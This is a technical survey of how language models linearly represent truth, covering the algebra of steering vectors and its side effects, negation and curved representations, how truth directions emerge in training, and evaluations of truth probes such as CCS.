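Negation can prevent a single half-space from capturing truth. Suppose a layer stores just two numbers about a statement: $p$ is 1 if the city and country belong together and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise. True statements are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and false ones are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the true statements from the false ones, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½), so truth is not atomic here. The true statements lie in the strip where $p+q$ is between ½ and 1½, which is the intersection of two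 half-spaces. In terms of matrices, the concept has dimension two, and two different valuations make a statement true.

Suppose the next layer combines $p$ and $q$ and stores the result as a third number, 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A single direction is then enough to represent truth at that layer. Truth can therefore be composite at one layer and atomic at the next, so a count of truth directions means little unless we know which layer it describes.

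### The definitions compared

| Definition | What counts as one concept | What would refute a claim that a given concept fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong linear representation hypothesis | Any feature the network uses | One feature that is not a direction |
| Weak linear representation hypothesis | Some unspecified features | In practice, nothing |
| Word pairs (Park and colleagues) | A two-valued contrast that word pairs express | Pair differences that align no better than those of random pairs |
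| Storage and readout (Garg and colleagues) | A feature with a representation vector and a probe vector | No probe vector recovers the feature within the allowed error |
| Fixed setting (Lee and colleagues) | One feature in a named model, location and dataset | For formation, no linear readout within the tolerance; for use, an intervention without the expected change in output |
| Linear map (Rajendran and colleagues) | A matrix of one or more rows; an atom has one | For an atom, inputs with the same value that do not lie near a common flat surface |
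| Irreducible feature (Engels and colleagues) | A set of coordinates that does not split | A rotation and shift that splits it into independent or non-co-occurring parts |
| Hierarchy | A vector for each category, with perpendicular steps to its subcategories | Angles further from 90 degrees than chance allows; passing proves little, since nonsense categories pass too |
| Concept cone | All the directions that produce one behaviour | A direction inside the cone that does not produce it |
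| Intersection of half-spaces | A set of attributes, each with a direction and a threshold | An input that meets every threshold but lacks the concept, or the reverse |

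## What one steering vector can do to a composite concept

If we write a concept as a matrix, we can calculate what a single steering vector can do to it. Rajendran and colleagues used this approach to explain why adding the average difference between activations for true and false answers makes a model more truthful. They call the argument heuristic and make no formal claims for it, but its core is a few lines of linear algebra.

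### The equation for a steering vector

Suppose every false input has the valuation $b_0$ and every true input has the valuation $b_1$. A false input's activation $h$ then satisfies $Ah = b_0$, and the steering vector $v$ must take it to $b_1$:

$$A(h+v) = b_1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Av = b_1 - b_0$$

The activation $h$ has dropped out, so a vector that corrects one false input corrects them all. This holds however many atoms the concept has. Take an invented concept with two atoms in a three-dimensional space:

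$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_0 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row requires the first coordinate of $v$ to be 2. The bottom row requires the first two coordinates to add up to 1, so $v = (2, -1, c)$ for any number $c$. With $c = 0$, adding $v$ moves a false input from (0, 0, 5) to (2, −1, 5), which has the valuation (2, 1), so one vector has changed two atoms by different amounts.

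A single vector can therefore steer a composite concept if the atoms are linearly independent, because the equation then has a solution for any $b_0$ and $b_1$. Finding two truth directions with probes does not by itself show that a single steering vector will fail. This assumes that all false inputs share one valuation and all true inputs share another. If two false inputs need different changes in valuation, no single vector can produce both, because $Av$ is the same for every input.

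The free number $c$ changes something that has nothing to do with the concept. Rajendran and colleagues therefore single out the shortest solution,

$$v^* = A^{+}(b_1 - b_0)$$

where $A^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, equal to $A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$ when the rows are independent. In the example, $v^* = (2, -1, 0)$. Every other solution is $v^* + n$ with $An = 0$, and since $n$ is perpendicular to $v^*$, it adds length without changing the concept. The vector $v^*$ also leaves alone any other concept whose rows are perpendicular to those of $A$.

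But other concepts may not be perpendicular to $A$. In the earlier example of texts about happy cats, the shortest vector that raises the cat reading by a given amount points along the cat probe, so it also lowers happiness. A longer vector, along the direction that stores "cat", avoids lowering happiness. So the shortest vector is the least intrusive only if the concepts we want to protect are perpendicular to $A$, and whether they are depends on the choice of inner product.

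The equation also applies only to false inputs. A true input that receives the same vector ends up at $2b_1 - b_0$, which in the three-dimensional example is (4, 2) instead of (2, 1). *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a steering function that moves only the inputs lacking the desired property. Steering this selectively requires knowing which inputs are false.

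Many vectors can also steer identically if later layers ignore the differences between them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if a small change $n$ to the activation has no effect on the model's output, then $v$ and $v + n$ steer identically, and no experiment on outputs can show which of them represents the concept. They added random vectors perpendicular to $v$ in two models, for five traits including truthfulness, and the scores for each trait barely changed. They also compared the difference of means with the main direction of variation in the same data. For sentiment in a Llama model, these two vectors had similar measured effects despite a cosine of −0.54. This result supports their conclusion only if both vectors noticeably steered the model, since two vectors that do almost nothing would also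 have similar measured effects.

### What averaging contrast pairs recovers

In practice nobody knows $A$, $b_0$ or $b_1$. A researcher has contrast pairs, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. The difference within pair $i$ can be split into

$$\eta_i = v^* + r_i, \qquad A r_i = 0$$

where $r_i$ contains everything else that differs between the two answers, such as their tone or sentence length. A single $\eta_i$ makes a poor steering vector, because it would impose the incidental differences of one pair on every other input. The average over $N$ pairs is

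$$\bar\eta = v^* + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

If the questions are varied enough that the $r_i$ are uncorrelated and have mean zero, they largely cancel when averaged over $N$ pairs. The typical length of the remainder is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth of the unrelated change found in one pair.

If the $r_i$ have a nonzero average $m$, $\bar\eta$ approaches $v^* + m$ instead, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested a bias of this sort in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, by subtracting the average of all the class means from the mean for the target concept. They compared a dataset with a natural mix of topics to one of equal size that drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.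 With the skewed data, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

Pairing true and false answers to the same question controls for topic, but not for a feature that regularly accompanies truth within the pairs, such as caution if the true answers are nearly always the more cautious ones. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes the general problem that each learned vector can change every concept in a linear mixture when the data determine the concept shifts only up to that mixture. Separating the concepts requires pairs that vary one concept at a time.

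Rajendran and colleagues add that any weighted combination of the pair differences satisfies the steering equation exactly. This needs a condition on the weights:

$$A\sum_i w_i\eta_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)(b_1 - b_0)$$

The right-hand side equals $b_1 - b_0$ only if the weights sum to one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.8 on two pairs would make the change 70% too large, and weights of 0.6 and −0.6 would leave the concept unchanged. The paper's method uses similarities between sentences as weights, which can be negative, and then rescales the resulting vector. Rescaling sets the vector's length, and a researcher can then tune the strength, but rescaling can't fix weights whose sum is zero or negative. Very uneven weights also weaken the cancellation, because a few pairs then supply most of the average.

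The difference of means can also be justified without pairs or a matrix $A$. Singh and colleagues proved that, among all functions $Wh + b$ that give the false group the same mean as the true group, a shift by the difference of means moves the false group's activations least, measured by average squared distance. Once the means match, no linear probe can distinguish the steered group from the true one better than chance. If the spread of the two groups must also match, a shift is generally not enough, and $W$ has to stretch or rotate the activations.

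Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, reach a similar condition through optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. When two clouds of activations are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and have the same covariance, the best map between them is a pure shift. They argue that real activations often form several clusters instead, and show that the activations of harmful prompts cluster by type.

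### Affirmative and negated statements

These results concern whole groups of statements. A shift can move the group of false statements exactly onto the group of true ones and still put each individual statement in the wrong place. In the invented example below, the horizontal axis is general truth, and the vertical axis is a part of the truth signal that changes sign when a statement contains "not". Researchers using probes have found a similar dependence on negation in real models.

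| Statement | Activation | After adding (2, 0) | After adding (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| False affirmative | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| True negated | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| False negated | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

Moving a false affirmative statement to the true affirmatives takes a displacement of (2, 2), and moving a false negated statement to the true negated ones takes (2, −2). With equal numbers of each, the average displacement is (2, 0).

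This average moves the false affirmative to (1, −1), where true negated statements lie, and the false negated statement to (1, 1), where true affirmatives lie. The steered false statements now occupy the same two points as the true ones, so their mean and covariance match and no probe could tell the two groups apart at this layer. But every steered statement is now among true statements of the opposite polarity. Optimal transport would choose the same shift, because the true statements of the same polarity are farther away.

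Whether this is a failure depends on what later layers use. If they use only the horizontal axis, truth is atomic, with $A = (1\;\;0)$, and (2, 0) equals the ideal vector $v^*$. If they use both axes, there are two false valuations and two true ones, and the assumption behind the steering equation no longer holds. The model might then treat "Tokyo is in France" like a true sentence containing "not". A real model would probably also store the word "not" elsewhere in the activation, so the steered vector would combine signals that never occur together in ordinary text.

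A researcher who collects only affirmative statements gets the vector (2, 2). Adding it moves false affirmative statements to where true ones lie, but it moves a false negated statement to (1, 3), where no statements lie. The general-truth coordinate is correct, but the vertical coordinate rises from 1 to 3 instead of falling to −1.

The same vector also fails as a probe. The dot product with (1, 1) is 2 for true affirmatives and −2 for false ones, but 0 for every negated statement, true or false. The probe would mislead anyone using it to check the steering, because steering raises the false negated statement's score from 0 to 4, higher than that of any unsteered true statement.

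Different weighted averages can also have different effects, even when the weights sum to one. If three quarters of the pairs are affirmative, the average is (2, 1), which moves the false affirmative statement to (1, 0) and the false negated statement to (1, 2). The steering vector therefore depends on the proportion of affirmative pairs in the dataset. Adding more pairs in the same proportions would only estimate (2, 1) more precisely.

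Disagreement among the pair differences may mean that inputs need different displacements. In the example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) are perpendicular, and each is 45 degrees from their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual differences align with the steering vector, and attributes failures to using a constant change to approximate one that varies. But unrelated differences that cancel in the average can also cause disagreement, so low alignment alone doesn't establish that inputs need different displacements. Comparing the averages for separate groups, such as affirmative and negated statements, would distinguish the two cases.

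*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) measured how context displaces a concept's activations in four models. The results suggest that one vector often captures part of the required change but leaves much of it unexplained. No principal direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variance in the displacements. They do share a component, however, because the reported angular spread puts a typical displacement only about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in so large a space would be nearly perpendicular. These measurements cover displacements by context in general, and truthfulness may behave differently.

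### Atoms shared with another concept

A vector can satisfy the steering equation and still change another concept unintentionally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an activation stores an answer's support from evidence, caution and detail. Truthfulness consists of support and caution, with the valuation (0, 0) for an untruthful answer and (2, 1) for a truthful one. Helpfulness consists of caution and detail, with the valuation (0, 1) for a helpful answer.

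An answer that is helpful but untruthful is at (0, 0, 1). The ideal truthfulness vector is (2, 1, 0), and adding it gives (2, 1, 1). This corrects the truthfulness valuation but also changes the helpfulness valuation from (0, 1) to (1, 1), because the answer has become more cautious.

Better data can't prevent this, because any vector that produces the truthful valuation must raise caution by 1, and caution is part of helpfulness. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the two concepts actually share atoms, since helpfulness fell in earlier experiments as researchers steered more strongly toward truthfulness.

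Overlap without a shared atom is less serious. Suppose one concept has the row (1, 0) and another has the almost parallel row (1, 0.1). Adding the vector (1, −10) raises the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Avoiding the side effect requires a vector about ten times as long as (1, 0), and adding it may push the activation far from anything the model normally produces.

A vector can avoid only a limited number of concepts in this way. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so three independent concepts in a plane, for example, must overlap. Once the other concepts' rows span the whole space, every vector changes at least one of them. Some interference is therefore unavoidable when concepts outnumber dimensions,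 but, as with superposition, it can be small.

Gao and colleagues also use overlap to explain why the same steering vector works on one text and fails on another. In their model, the change a text needs is a sum of concept directions in proportions specific to that text, so a shared vector is off by a different amount each time. They argue that the size of this error is predictable but its effect is not, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same overall difference.

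Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. Random vectors hardly changed the scores, so disturbing the activations in general can't explain the side effects.

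Their results also conflict with the simple geometric picture. If each behaviour $i$ were an atom with row $b_i$, the shortest vector that raises it by 1 would change behaviour $j$ by $b_i^\top b_j/\lVert b_i\rVert^2$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ can change the size of this effect but not its sign. Yet in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A linear model can still produce opposite signs if the vector that stores a behaviour differs from the vector used to read it, and nonlinear processing in later layers could also produce them.

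### One strength for inputs with different needs

Changing the steering strength $\alpha$ multiplies every atom's shift by the same number. In the earlier two-atom example, the steering vector changes the valuation by (2, 1), which moves false inputs from (0, 0) to (2, 1). If some false inputs start at (0, −1) instead, they need a change of (2, 2) to reach the same valuation. Strength 1 leaves their second atom at 0 instead of 1, and strength 2 brings it to 1 but raises the first atom to 4 instead of 2.

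The excess is harmless if truth only requires each atom to exceed a threshold, because a strong enough vector then works for every false input, even though their valuations differ. If there is also an upper limit, the excess is harmful. In the earlier negation example, true statements lay in a strip where $p + q$ was between ½ and 1½. False affirmative statements had a sum of 0, and false negated statements had a sum of 2. A vector that raises the sum enough to correct the affirmative statements pushes the negated ones further from the strip, so no strength corrects both.

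Even for a single concept, the best steering strength can vary with the input. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed difference-of-means steering in a simplified language model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. As strength increases, each token's score changes at a constant rate, but the model converts scores into probabilities that must sum to one. Tokens with a moderate rate therefore become more probable at first, then less probable as the tokens with the highest rate take a larger share. They proved that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, and that the strength at which they peak depends on the token and context. Experiments on eleven language models agreed with the theory. The proof treats each concept as a separate set of tokens, such as lower-case letters, and this fits truthfulness as poorly as word pairs do.

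### Curved representations

The calculations so far assume that inputs with the same valuation lie on a flat surface. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a concept's values lie along a curve, such as the loop formed by the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved activations from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the loop. The model's answer passed through the days in order when the activations followed the loop. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day.

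Geometry explains this. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, in a region that corresponds to no day. Steering along that line at full strength still reaches Thursday, but steering at half strength does not produce a day halfway between.

Steering can still work on a concept with just two values if its representation is curved, because only the endpoint matters, but the curve makes the steering strength harder to choose. On a flat surface, a small error in strength makes the model represent a statement as slightly more or less true than intended, but on a curved surface it can move the activation to a point that represents no degree of truth.

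## Truth directions in models trained from scratch

Training creates the truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model. Most training text isn't labelled as true or false, though, and it isn't obvious how such a label would help a model that only predicts the next word. To find out why the direction forms, researchers have trained small models on data they wrote themselves.

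### Why prediction rewards a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can predict the second better. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a related explanation, in which a model learns to recognise groups of truthful authors by features they share, such as a formal style. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to know whether a truth direction would form without such cues.

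They looked for co-occurrence in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were labeled "false". Both events were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis. An event counts as false here if the article presents it as not having happened, as in "the strike never took place", and an accurate article can contain many such sentences.

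The artificial training data is constructed so that the hypothesis holds. Each example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. Every subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Oslo Italy Lima". "True" here means only that the attribute usually follows the subject.

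We can calculate how much a model gains by detecting which kind of example it is reading. Suppose it has memorised every correct attribute. If it also detects that the example is true, it predicts $y'$ perfectly. If it detects that the example is false, it can only guess. A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge between the two cases. When there are many possible attributes, hedging raises its average prediction loss by

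$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is the uncertainty about whether the example is true. The gain from a truth signal is largest, at 1 bit per example, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only about 0.08 bits.

### Facts first, truth later

The main experiment used a transformer with one attention layer, one attention head and no feedforward layer, trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho = 0.99$. During training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activation at the second subject, where the model predicts the last attribute. The probes classified examples as true or false, with equal numbers of each.

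Within 1,000 training batches, the model had memorised the facts. It gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first pair was false. The probes began to work quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer after a false pair, which is how a truth signal lowers the loss.

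The truth signal took longer to appear when a larger share of the examples was true, as one would expect from the smaller gain. It still appeared when 99.9% were true, but not when all were true.

### How a mismatch becomes a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simpler version of the model, with fixed embeddings and equal attention to every token so far. Training gives its attention layer a matrix $W$ that treats subjects and attributes in opposite ways:

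$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here $e$ is a token's input vector, $u$ is its output vector, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the coefficients are positive. The subject "France" adds its stored attribute, "Paris", and subtracts itself. The attribute "Paris" adds its subject, "France", and subtracts itself. These terms partly or wholly cancel when the two tokens match, but all four remain when they don't, which makes the activation longer.

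A difference in length between activations does not by itself give a direction. In an invented example, each activation has three coordinates. One is the same for every statement, one is for "Paris" and one is for "Rome". The layer then applies normalisation, a standard step that in this model divides each activation by its length.

| Statement | Before normalisation | Length | After normalisation |
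|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris (true) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Italy, Rome (true) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome (false) | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | (0.33, 0.67, −0.67) |
| Italy, Paris (false) | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | (0.33, −0.67, 0.67) |

Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate the two groups, because the true statements lie at the midpoint of the false ones. After normalisation, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, so a threshold between those values separates them. The first coordinate does not depend on Paris or Rome, so the same direction works for every subject. Ravfogel and colleagues proved both results for their simplified model. In the fully trained one-layer model, the probes also did no better than chance before normalisation and succeeded after it.

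Normalisation also makes the model less certain after a false statement, because dividing by a greater length brings the scores of the possible next tokens closer together. So in this model, the truth signal measures how well the text agrees with the model's memory, and the model uses it to adjust its confidence.

The simplified model develops this mechanism even if all its training examples are true. The fully trained model does not, probably because it can learn where to attend. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that true examples shift attention toward the second subject and away from the first pair, which is useless if every example is true. False examples that occur together make the first pair useful, so the model keeps attending to it.

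### Checks in natural language and pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They paired each true sentence with another true one and each false sentence with another false one, and trained transformers with two, five or nine layers, this time including feedforward layers. The models again memorised first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the last layer separated them almost perfectly. But each model learned only one relation, such as which language a person speaks, so the experiment could not test whether one direction works for several relations.

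In the pretrained model Llama 3 8B, the correct answer to a question about someone's language was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but a model that continued a pattern of wrong answers would show it too. A steering experiment gives more specific evidence. The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 and added it at strength 3. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the direction affects the model's predictions, at least for questions about someone's language.

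They also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. In each test, a statement followed a context that was entirely true or entirely false, and the probe had to identify which kind of context it was.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
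| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap here, and the probe improves without a sudden jump while the model is still memorising, although the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation slows. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a large model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The results from pretrained models therefore support their account of why a truth signal is useful more strongly than their account of how a model computes it.

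### Why training favours linear codes

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect directions, based on the model's last step, predicting the next token. The paper assumes that text reflects hidden concepts, each with two possible values. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the person is royal but leaves their gender open. The next token then reveals the value of every concept.

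Part of their argument follows from the log-odds formula for "queen" and "king". Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". Then $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$ have the same dot product with the activation of every such context. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the subspace that those activations span.

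Real text rarely has such evenly matched odds, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about training. When the context settles gender, words of the other gender should have a probability of almost zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the relevant dot products further apart. Many sets of vectors would do this, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the error, tends toward some of them. They proved that, for a simplified part of the training problem, gradient descent turns the differences for all word pairs toward one common direction.

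In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between these differences was at least 0.97. The directions among the output vectors also nearly matched those among the activations. When the two match, one vector could serve for both probing and steering. In Llama 2 they matched only partially. Jiang and colleagues say one possible reason is that abstract concepts need not lie in a one-dimensional space.

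Like the word-pair framework of Park and colleagues, the theory covers only the last layer and doesn't fit truth, because the same word can complete either a true or a false statement. It makes linear representations less surprising in general, but it doesn't predict one for truth.

### Linear relations need frequent facts

Even simple factual relations are not always linear. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared existing models with their training text. For each relation, such as country and capital, they fitted a linear map from the subject's activation to the activation that produces the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

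The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and their answers appeared together in the training text. It averaged above 90% once they had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The researchers had versions of the two OLMo models from different stages of training, and it made little difference how early or late in training these models reached the threshold.

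A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time. Edits using the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim because they could not afford to retrain the models with different frequencies. Their linear maps are also matrices for particular relations, not a single direction for truth. Still, if large models detect false statements by comparing them with stored answers, a truth direction might work less well for rare facts, including some that the model can recall. None of these experiments tested that.

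### How the training data could produce several directions

Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments show that a truth direction can arise from patterns in text, without labels or any built-in notion of truth. They don't show that one direction covers every kind of truth in a large model. In their artificial data, each example has a single hidden truth value that applies to both statements, so the model needs only one signal. The data contains no negated statements and no writers who are reliable about history but not about medicine.

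Joshi and colleagues had varied the second of these. They trained a four-layer transformer on equations by four artificial authors, each identified by a token. The equations used between 8 and 20 operators, each with a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, two authors were mostly truthful about every operator and two were mostly untruthful. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers trained a probe on half the operators to predict whether the model's next answer would be truthful, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better on the first dataset, and its results varied much more between runs on the second.

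A domain-general direction may therefore depend on training text in which truthfulness about one subject correlates with truthfulness about others. However, the probe may have detected the type of author rather than whether an equation is true, because the author token largely determines the model's answer.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It found that transformers store the separate factors behind their training data in perpendicular subspaces when those factors are conditionally independent. If reliability about history and reliability about medicine were conditionally independent, we would expect a separate direction for each. In real text they are probably related but not identical, which would fit a shared direction alongside several domain-specific ones. Probing experiments can test how far truth directions transfer between subjects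 in large models.

Consistent falsehoods pose a different problem from the random errors in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, where no single wrong answer becomes common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones combined. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give it 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, so the models did not favour the correct solution.

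Krestnikov's result, though obtained without probes, matters for any truth signal that compares text with the model's memory. If the training text repeats a misconception more often than its correction, the model may store the misconception, and the signal would then mark it as true. Such a direction tracks the more common claim in the training text, and it would be least reliable on questions like those in TruthfulQA.

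## Reading truth with linear probes

Researchers can feed a large pretrained model true and false statements and check whether a probe on its activations can tell them apart. The probe usually can when the statements resemble those it was trained on. Researchers disagree about how well it does on negated statements, new subjects, new tasks and lies.

### A search without labels

A truth probe normally needs labels, so it may learn what the labellers believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-no question they wrote one text that answers "Yes", $x^+$, and one that answers "No", $x^-$. They then looked for a linear probe whose output $p$, a number between 0 and 1,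 minimises the average of

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term pushes one of the outputs towards zero. Neither term depends on which answers are right.

A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would also bring the sum to zero. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives both groups the same average score before it converts scores into probabilities.

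Across ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth that had trained on most of the datasets. Another test added wrongly answered questions before the prompt. This badly misled only UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS could therefore still recover correct answers from the activations when the model's output became less accurate. CCS did worse on GPT-J, at about 62%. GPT-J was the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design of current chat models.

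Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, when it may be something else.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt and tested CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell's method uses labelled statements to train probes that are small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. Levinstein and Herrmann trained these probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on a seventh. When the seventh topic was scientific facts, the probes were 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer.

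Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts fell to 37–41%. Adding the affirmative facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53–60%. A probe with no information would score 50%, so a score of 37% means the probe was detecting a real signal that tends to reverse when a statement contains "not".

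CCS did no better than chance in these tests, with accuracies of 50–57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. However, this probe had a hidden layer of 100 units. A linear probe could hardly have learned to detect negation after the average activation of each group was subtracted, and linear versions of CCS have since worked better on similar statements.

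The paper also argues that better training data can't fully ensure that a probe tracks truth. People can only label statements whose truth they agree on, and for such statements "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online". A probe for any of these properties would get a perfect score. CCS needs no labels, but the same properties pass its test. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to one.

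### Truth or close association

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler data. Each dataset follows a fixed template on one topic, and the models had almost certainly learned the facts needed to classify its statements as true or false. One dataset uses the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", another uses "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and others compare two numbers. They also added negated versions and statements that join two claims about cities with "and" or "or".

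"The Geometry of Truth" tests whether its probes detect probable text instead of true text. For plain statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigns to the text. For the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. A probe for probable text would therefore do badly on negated statements. Probes trained on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token scored worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets.

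To find where the models store truth, Marks and Tegmark ran a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true statement about Toronto. The replacement changed the model's verdict at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt. They took the activations they studied from the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13B model.

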